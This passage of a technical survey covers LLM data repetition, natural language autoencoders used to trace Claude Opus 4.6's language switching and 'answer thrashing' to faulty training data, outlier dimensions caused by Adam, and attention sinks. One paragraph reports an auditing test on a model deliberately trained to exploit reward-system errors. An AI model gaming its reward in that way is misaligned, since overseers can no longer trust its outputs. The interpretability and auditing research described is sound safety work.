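| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 344 million | 4.5 million tokens | 155 | Like training with two thirds of the computation |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 44 billion tokens | 4 | Loss 0.5% higher |
| *Galactica* | 120 billion | About 106 billion tokens | 4.25 | Overfitting only from the fifth pass |

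The findings are compatible because the harm depends on how many times each text is repeated and on how much repeated text there is. A model can memorize a small sample after a hundred passes. Four passes are too few to memorize 44 billion tokens, and at 3.64 bits per parameter, Muennighoff's model could store only about a quarter of them. Repeating the whole dataset also does harm eventually. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training.

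One prediction by Hernandez and colleagues fits poorly with the later results. They extrapolated their power laws and expected significant damage from as few as two repeats in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this assumed only 100 billion training tokens and would probably be too pessimistic for longer training. *Galactica*, with 120 billion parameters and 450 billion training tokens, showed no such damage in four passes.

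More recent work suggests that no single number of passes is safe for every model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the useful number of passes grows with dataset size, which a fixed $R^{*}$ doesn't account for. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each additional pass does more damage than the one before, especially when the model is large relative to its unique data. Developers still repeat selected parts of their data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the small model SmolLM2, whose progress levelled off early when its developers repeated mathematics data for about ten epochs.

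The advice against many passes applies to pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers. When the examples contained long written-out reasoning, many passes over a small set worked better than one pass over a larger set, with the number of training steps held equal.

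## Faulty fine-tuning data found by reading Claude Opus 4.6's activations

Even a small number of faulty fine-tuning examples can visibly change how a model answers. Anthropic saw two odd behaviours while training Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In other cases, the model worked out the right answer to a maths problem and then kept writing a wrong one.

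Researchers investigated both with a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, first described the tool and called it an "activation oracle". Three months later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explained how it works and renamed it.

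### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of the model. The verbalizer describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. For Opus 4.6, the activation is the residual stream at one token, about two thirds of the way through the layers. This activation replaces a token's embedding in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.

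Training adjusts both models so that the rebuilt vector comes closer to the original. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

This is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

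$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Suppose an activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$. The squared distance is 0.08. If that is typical, and guessing the average gives 0.4, the FVE is 0.8.

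The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The verbalizer's reward increases as the reconstruction gets closer to the original activation.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early experiments the text degenerated into garbled strings even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would use to predict the next token of a passage. This fine-tuning gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the two models had developed a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French,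 which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description mentions a rabbit at the line break, before the second line begins. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the residual stream at that point. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house" instead. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines.

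### English prompts and Russian replies

One of the prompts that an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian was a distressed person's message beginning "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". At "next", the sixth word, the verbalizer's description included "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it referred to "broken English, likely translated from Russian". The most obvious link to Russian is the word "vodka", but it comes after both positions. Attention can't use later positions, so "vodka" couldn't have influenced either description.

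Anthropic got a consistent result with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that breaks an activation into a sum of learned features. Researchers can interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. A feature that promotes "Russia" and "Moscow" was also active at "next".

The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian, so the reply didn't depend on the most obvious cue. This check can be done without access to activations, but it covers only one word in one prompt.

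They also took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model started writing in it, and kept appearing. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

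The guesses came so early and were so persistent that the researchers suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Such a prompt contains no request for a Russian answer, but a translation can keep traces of the original, such as unusual phrasing. A model that learns to infer the original language from these traces can predict the response better, so training would reward this inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they later found training data matching this description.

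The guess was specific, so its success is fairly good evidence. But the researchers don't say how many pairs were faulty, which languages were involved or how they found them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and describes the data as the cause of the switching. To establish that, someone would have to train the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the switching stopped.

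Neither the paper nor the summary reports such a test, or says whether the data was corrected and what effect that had. The system card's account of the switching doesn't mention the data. It attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions" of Opus 4.6, which suggests the switching became rarer before release, but the card gives no rates and no reason.

It is also unclear how much the researchers needed the activations. A language-identification program could have listed every English prompt with a response in another language, and the symptom itself might have suggested such a search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the NLA mentioned Russian without being asked about it. A tool that answers questions about activations might have guessed "yes" if someone had asked whether the user was Russian.

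A test with a known answer supports both views. The researchers had an automated auditor look for the root cause of odd behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward system. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one. When it could search the pretraining data, which contained planted documents about those errors, the search worked well and the NLA did not improve the results. The NLA did help when the auditor could search data from every training stage, apparently because the auditor then looked mainly in the fine-tuning data.

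### False details and high costs

The descriptions contain many false details. In the couplet example, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Another language model compared each claim in the descriptions with the source text and found 76 to 93 percent unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names. The descriptions still carried a lot of information, since a model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

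By that standard, "the text opens with Russian" is false too, because the message opens in English. It was still a useful clue, since a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues. In an experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A low reconstruction error therefore can't confirm that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker.

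Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Both kinds of claim were more often true when they checked them against source texts. The language result fits both recommendations, since it is a broad theme that recurred through long stretches of each transcript. However, the checks covered only claims about the text, which are easier to verify than claims about what the model has inferred.

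The verbalizer may also have learned from the same faulty pairs, because it was a fine-tuned early version of Opus 4.6. If so, it could have produced "Russian" from an activation that represented only slightly unusual English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can in principle infer more than the activation contains. The SAE feature makes this error less likely for the vodka prompt, because an SAE is much simpler and less able to add information that the activation lacks. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check for the other four transcripts.

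The method's compute requirements limit its use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and monitoring a whole training run is infeasible. Training an NLA is also demanding: for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

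### Computing 24 and writing 48

The second case began with a geometry problem that Opus 4.6 worked on during training. The model had to find the area $S$ of a triangle and reached the equation

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12,$$

which gives $S = 24$. It repeatedly derived 24 and then wrote 48. Between attempts it wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and "I think a demon has possessed me". After a last correct derivation of 24, it gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

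The fault was in the reinforcement learning data. For maths problems, the training program compares the model's final answer with a stored label and rewards a match. The label for this problem was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their appendix that they already suspected memorized problems with incorrect labels when they applied the NLA, so this explanation did not come from reading activations. In the main text, they give the NLA more credit, presenting the case as another in which its descriptions helped trace a behaviour to training data. Solving a problem is also enough to confirm that its label is wrong, without reading activations.

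The inspection did add evidence about how the wrong label led to the wrong answer. The researchers computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features inside the model influence one another and the output. They used it to trace the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. At one token of the problem statement, the verbalizer's output included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

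Both results indicate that the number 48 was present in the model before it had calculated anything. An arithmetic slip is therefore unlikely. It is more likely that the model had memorized 48 along with the problem and that the memorized answer competed with the calculated one. The attribution graph is the stronger evidence because it connects the early feature to the output, while the description only suggests that the number was represented. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then writes 24, but the system card doesn't report one for this case.

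Anthropic also looked for features related to emotions. A panic and anxiety feature was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Anthropic estimated that this feature was active in about 0.5 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. A frustration feature was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model was stuck on a difficult integral. Anthropic reports these findings in its assessment of the model's welfare. They don't help explain the wrong answer, because the same features are also active when there is no thrashing.

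The wrong-label explanation later turned out to be too narrow. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic reported the same loops in other situations, such as when the model tried to write one variable name in a program and kept producing another. It concluded that memorized sequences of any kind can cause thrashing. Wrong labels still explain the triangle problem well, since the researchers knew what training had rewarded there.

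Thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 percent of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6's. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Corrected labels could have contributed to the decrease, but Anthropic doesn't attribute it to any change in the data.

### The error with 9.8 and 9.11

Researchers have also looked inside models for the cause of a more familiar mistake with numbers, the claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Steinhardt's conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* listed it among the puzzles studied with Monitor, an interface that shows automatically written descriptions of a model's neurons. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the mistake depends on the prompt's format. The model was always wrong when the prompt marked the question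 with "Q:" and the answer with "A:", and always right with a plainer format. Copying the attention output of layer 10 from a correct run into a faulty one repaired the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Neither Claude case includes an intervention this direct. But Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where repeated trials of one prompt should give the same result, so the 1,000 trials provide little more evidence than one. Only two of the five number pairs in the study triggered the error, and the repair worked for one of them. Sandoval explains the mistake in terms of attention heads but doesn't identify any training data behind it.

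## Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimizer

Outlier dimensions are coordinates of the residual stream that are unusually large across many tokens and layers. They seem to come mainly from Adam, the standard optimizer, rather than from the training text. The architecture also contributes.

### A few coordinates that models depend on

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, described such coordinates in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanked-out words, and in several related models. They examined the gain and the bias (an added constant) that LayerNorm learns for each coordinate. In BERT-base, only two of the 768 coordinates had both an extreme gain and an extreme bias in at least half of the layers.

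Setting these few weights to zero severely degraded the models. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing 48 weights raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 weights at random coordinates raised it only to 2.00. Removing one coordinate from GPT-2 raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

The coordinates seem arbitrary, since two published versions of BERT-base have outliers in different places. A model can also learn to work without its outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning it on a task, its scores fell by less than 3 points, compared with 9 to 44 points when they zeroed them after fine-tuning.

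In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied larger models that predict the next token. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, but they fell in only six dimensions. No model had more than seven outlier dimensions, yet removing them raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for removing seven random dimensions.

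Outliers spread as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of affected text positions from 35 to 75 percent. The increase is smooth when the models are ordered by perplexity, though it looks sudden when they are ordered by size.

### How one outlier spoils the rounding

Outliers are a practical problem because of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. A common 8-bit method scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127 or −127, and then rounds them all to whole numbers:

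$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\, x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

The values 0.2, −0.5 and 0.8 can be stored together in steps of about 0.006. If a fourth value of 60 shares their scale, the steps grow to about 0.47.

| Original value | Recovered without the outlier | Recovered with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

With 4 bits, whole numbers from −7 to 7 are available and the steps grow to 8.6, so all three values become zero.

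This rounding raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion parameters from 12.45 to 19.08, which is worse than a model half its size with the same rounding. Dettmers and colleagues fixed this without needing to know what caused the outliers. They located the outlier dimensions, about 0.1 percent of the total, and kept them in 16 bits. They multiplied everything else in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row and column, and perplexity returned to 12.45. The method roughly halves the memory a model needs, so a model with 175 billion parameters could run on one server with eight consumer graphics cards.

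### Why no coordinate should stand out

The cause was a puzzle because rotating the residual stream and its matrices together leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity, a layer that reads the stream vector $x$ through a matrix $W$ computes

$$Wx = (WR^\top)(Rx).$$

A model may well need a feature with a large value, but that feature could point in any direction. In a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, a feature of length 60 in a random direction would add only about $60/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.94$ to a typical coordinate. The need for large values therefore doesn't explain why large features line up with single coordinates.

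Elhage and colleagues measured this alignment with kurtosis. For a vector with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1 and the rest are 0. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore, so the kurtosis is

$$\frac{1/4096}{(1/4096)^2} = 4096.$$

Numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like Gaussian draws, so a stream without special coordinates should also have a kurtosis of about 3. Some researchers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", which is about 0 for such a stream.

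### Ruling out normalization and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis far above 3 in the activations of a model with 200 million parameters. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so something in the model or its training favoured the original coordinates.

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own gain. But replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, and therefore treats all directions alike, did not remove them. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

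Limited numerical precision is another possible explanation for outlier dimensions, but one test counts against it. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If so, rotating a trained model should raise its loss, but rotation changed the loss by less than training from a different random initialization does.

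They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, and the outliers vanished from the stream but reappeared inside the layers, in the coordinates used to store the layers' weights. In the other, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, and only slight traces of outliers remained. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need outliers to perform well.

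This left Adam as the strongest known operation that depends on the coordinates of the weights. The argument is by elimination, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed another mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Adam's rescaling is easiest to see on the first step, when its running averages are just the gradient $g$ and its square. The update $-\alpha\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ is then almost exactly $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, whereas plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\alpha g$.

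Now rotate the weights by $R$, which turns the gradient into $Rg$, take a step, and rotate back:

$$\text{gradient descent: } R^\top(-\alpha Rg) = -\alpha g, \qquad \text{Adam: } R^\top\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(Rg)\big) \ne -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \text{ in general.}$$

For example, let the gradient be $(3, 1)$. If we ignore the factor $-\alpha$, Adam steps along $(1, 1)$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the gradient is $(1.41, 2.83)$ and Adam again steps along $(1, 1)$, but rotating this step back gives $(1.41, 0)$. Gradient descent steps along $(3, 1)$ with or without the rotation.

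So Adam can favour individual coordinates, but the algebra doesn't show that it will make a few of them extremely large. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) lists the exact mechanism as an open question.

### Training the same model without Adam

Caples and Neuhaus ran the test that Elhage and colleagues had not run. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them separately for each weight. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

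According to Dettmers and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues showed in 2022 that whether outliers emerge is related to how often tokens occur in the training data. Caples and Neuhaus trained both models on the same text, so token frequency alone can't explain the outliers. It may still influence which features grow large, while the optimizer determines whether they become concentrated in single coordinates.

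*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. One of them, RMSProp, rescales each weight's update as Adam does but has no momentum.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | 3.2 | 33.4 |
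| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The gradient-descent models trained for eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. The kurtosis figures suggest that per-weight rescaling causes the outliers, since RMSProp produces them without momentum, and momentum alone produces hardly any.

Kaul and colleagues introduced OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's rescaling but does it in rotated coordinates. Each group of weights has its own random rotation $Q$, fixed throughout training. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by $Q$, computes Adam's step from the result, and multiplies the step by $Q^\top$ before applying it to the weights.

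In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0 for all tokens after the first. For the first token, where the values are most extreme, it fell from 1,657 to 3.1, which is the paper's headline figure. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the standard model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578, but the new model's only from 13.3 to 13.6.

These models also used a single gain in each normalization layer and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. OrthoAdam needed both of these architectural changes to keep kurtosis low. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis was 3.0 with both changes, 323 with the ordinary softmax, and 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate. In a small Llama-2 model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of later tokens at about 170, and adding the modified softmax reduced it to 6.9. These results suggest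 that attention to the first token and outlier dimensions interact, although Kaul and colleagues describe them as unrelated problems.

### Normalization and similar token vectors

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found another sign that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. Changing the type of normalization did not prevent them, as Elhage and colleagues had found, but removing the normalization layers greatly reduced them. To keep training stable, the researchers scaled down each layer's output and limited the size of the attention scores. In models with 7 billion parameters trained with a version of Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard design but stayed below 10 with the new one, at about the same loss.

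Unlike Elhage and colleagues, they compute kurtosis by first averaging each coordinate's size over many tokens, and they do not subtract the mean. Their kurtosis therefore ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates.

This version has a useful link to how similar the tokens' vectors are. Let $X$ be a table with $n$ token vectors $x_a$ as rows and $d$ coordinates as columns, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

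$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \ne j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b} (x_a \cdot x_b)^2.$$

If all the token vectors point in nearly the same direction, the right side of the identity is large, so at least one term on the left must be large too. That term could be the correlations between coordinates rather than the kurtosis, so the identity doesn't prove that similar vectors cause outliers. But in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar token vectors.

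Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, as did a larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's rescaling. But the larger $\epsilon$ slowed learning considerably in the 7-billion-parameter model. An optimizer called SOAP worked better in smaller models. It runs Adam in rotated coordinates, as OrthoAdam does, but derives the rotation from the gradients instead of choosing it at random.

8-bit quantization raised the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model from 16.00 to 63.4 with the standard design and optimizer, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 with SOAP and no normalization layers.

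### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Rotating coordinates is expensive at scale, so Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, turned to Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek later used for most of DeepSeek-V4. Muon arranges the gradients of a weight matrix as a matrix $G$, factors it into two rotations and a list of strengths, and discards the strengths:

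$$G = U\Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; UV^\top.$$

Rotating the stream by $R$ changes $G$ to $RG = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$ and the update to $R(UV^\top)$, which is the same step in the new coordinates. Muon itself therefore has no preferred coordinates.

Park and colleagues combined Muon with a single gain in each normalization layer, but trained the embeddings with Adam because Muon was slower there. To stop outliers from spreading out of the embeddings, they added a learned matrix after the input embeddings and another before the output embeddings. Both matrices can be merged into the embeddings after training.

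The models used to test the combinations had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, and the 4-bit column shows results with the weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all in 4-bit precision.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Score in 16 bits | Score in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
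| Muon | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon, also for the embeddings | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, embedding matrices | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, single gain | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, single gain, embedding matrices | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Muon alone barely helped, and the single gain made the largest difference. Park and colleagues didn't include a model that combined Adam with the other two changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributes to the final result. The earlier experiments suggest that Muon matters, since models with Adam and a single gain still had outliers.

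After training on one trillion tokens, the model trained with the full recipe scored 35.7 at 4-bit precision, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training was only about 2 percent slower. Attention heads in the full-recipe model still placed much of their attention on the first token, so this pattern doesn't require outliers.

Developers can also remove much of the damage after training by rotating the model so that each outlier spreads over many coordinates. With simple 4-bit rounding, the Adam model had a perplexity of 14,476 and the new model 45.9. With SpinQuant, which learns suitable rotations, the perplexities were 14.9 and 13.7. Rotation methods rely on the same symmetry that made outliers puzzling, and some add computation each time the model runs. Preventing outliers still gave the better result, but by a much smaller margin than the benchmark scores suggest.

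### Fewer outliers don't guarantee better quantization

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with smaller outliers degrade less when quantized. They used six optimizers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For each size, they compared models with the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits without any special treatment.

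Neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one predicted the models' accuracy. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio, yet its largest model averaged 47.75 percent on three benchmarks after rounding, compared with 62.51 percent for AdamW. Shampoo, the optimizer from which SOAP takes its rotations, had the highest ratio and the best result, 63.88 percent. SOAP, which had done well in 8 bits, came last among the models with 760 million parameters.

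The explanation that Vlassis and colleagues offer is that outliers affect the new error at each layer, while most of the final error comes from earlier layers. Let $h$ be an activation vector in the original model and $h^q$ the same vector in the rounded one. They split the relative error into three parts:

$$\frac{\lVert h^q-h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2} = A + B + C.$$

Here $A$ is the error inherited from earlier layers, $B$ is the error the current layer adds, and $C$ is the interaction between them. $A$ was nearly always by far the largest, and the Muon models' weight matrices amplified inherited errors the most. The total error at the last layer predicted accuracy well, but computing it requires quantizing the model first.

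This comparison measured outliers only at the output of the last transformer layer, so it could have missed outliers elsewhere. Its results also don't contradict those of Park and colleagues, whose model trained with Muon alone did poorly in 4 bits too. But low kurtosis is not a sufficient goal when choosing an optimizer. Even in the experiments by He and colleagues, where lower kurtosis generally accompanied less rounding damage, one change lowered the standard model's kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 but raised its 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 216.2.

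### Outliers during 4-bit training

Developers now also want to train models in 4 bits, so it matters when outliers occur during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracks them through training in NVFP4, an Nvidia format that gives each small block of numbers its own scale. An outlier therefore makes rounding less accurate only within its block.

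Early in training, large values appeared in one coordinate and then another. Later they settled in a small, fixed set, which Dong and colleagues call hot channels. They trace the large values to softmax, which gives some tokens almost no weight only when the scores are widely separated, and to the many current MLPs that multiply two projections of the same vector. As the weights of the two projections become more alike during training, doubling the input can nearly quadruple the output.

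Models with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, had fewer extreme weights overall but still had spikes within individual blocks. Removing softmax would therefore not be enough to make 4-bit training safe.

Because the hot channels stay in place, a training program can search for them periodically instead of at every step. Dong and colleagues estimate the rounding error in those channels and add it back to the layer's output. They also keep a few sensitive operations in higher precision. Together, these measures reduced the excess loss relative to 16-bit training from 0.94 to 0.58 percent in a linear-attention model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens.

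## Attention sinks: why heads attend to a meaningless first token

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token, so a model that runs for days eventually has to drop some entries. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that a model that keeps only the most recent tokens can collapse once the first few tokens leave the cache.

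They gave Llama-2-13B a book of 65,000 tokens and a cache with room for 1,024.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newline characters and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Newline characters worked nearly as well as the original opening tokens, so the model depends on having tokens in those positions but hardly at all on their meaning.

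The size of the collapse varies a lot between models. In a second test, losing the first tokens raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 3,359.95, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.12 to 17.90. One initial token was enough to restore Falcon-7B, while Llama-2-7B needed about four.

The repair, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones, and numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of in the text. It needs no retraining. Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, and the method ran up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent window for each new token. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37 percent correctly with StreamingLLM and 0.12 percent when only recent tokens were kept. The method doesn't lengthen the model's memory, since the model can't use text dropped from the cache. Nvidia and Hugging Face,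 among others, have added it to their software for running models.

### Somewhere to put the weight

Xiao and colleagues found the reason by averaging attention maps from Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. In the first two layers, heads attended mostly to recent tokens, but in all the later layers they attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point to work from 2019 that had already described the pattern as "null attention" and, in BERT, as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

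The usual explanation is that a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its softmax weights somewhere, and does almost nothing if they go to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head scores the sink at 10 and 999 other tokens at 0. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999\,e^{0}} = \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025} \approx 0.957,$$

and each other token gets 1/23,025. If the sink leaves the cache, each of the others gets 1/999, which is about 23 times as much. The head used to add about 4 percent of the average of the other tokens' values to the residual stream, and now it adds the whole average. Many heads in nearly every layer make this error at once, which probably explains why the model breaks down instead of getting slightly worse.

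The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its key and value never depend on the rest of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured these vectors in Llama-3-8B. The first token's value vector was much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key was short too, but it pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gave it high scores. (In the residual stream, by contrast, the same token carries the enormous values known as massive activations.)

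Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, a special token that many developers put before every text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the start marker.

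### Training with a dedicated sink token

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several sinks because no single token opens every training example. Llama 2's developers added start markers before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters each. The first was standard, and the second had a learned placeholder token at the start of every training example. The third used a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which acts like an additional token whose key and value are zero. The table gives perplexity for a cache of 1,024 tokens.

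| Model | No initial tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Modified softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needed only that one sink, and its benchmark scores were about the same as the standard model's. It also depended more on its sink. Without any initial tokens, its performance collapsed, while the standard model got moderately worse.

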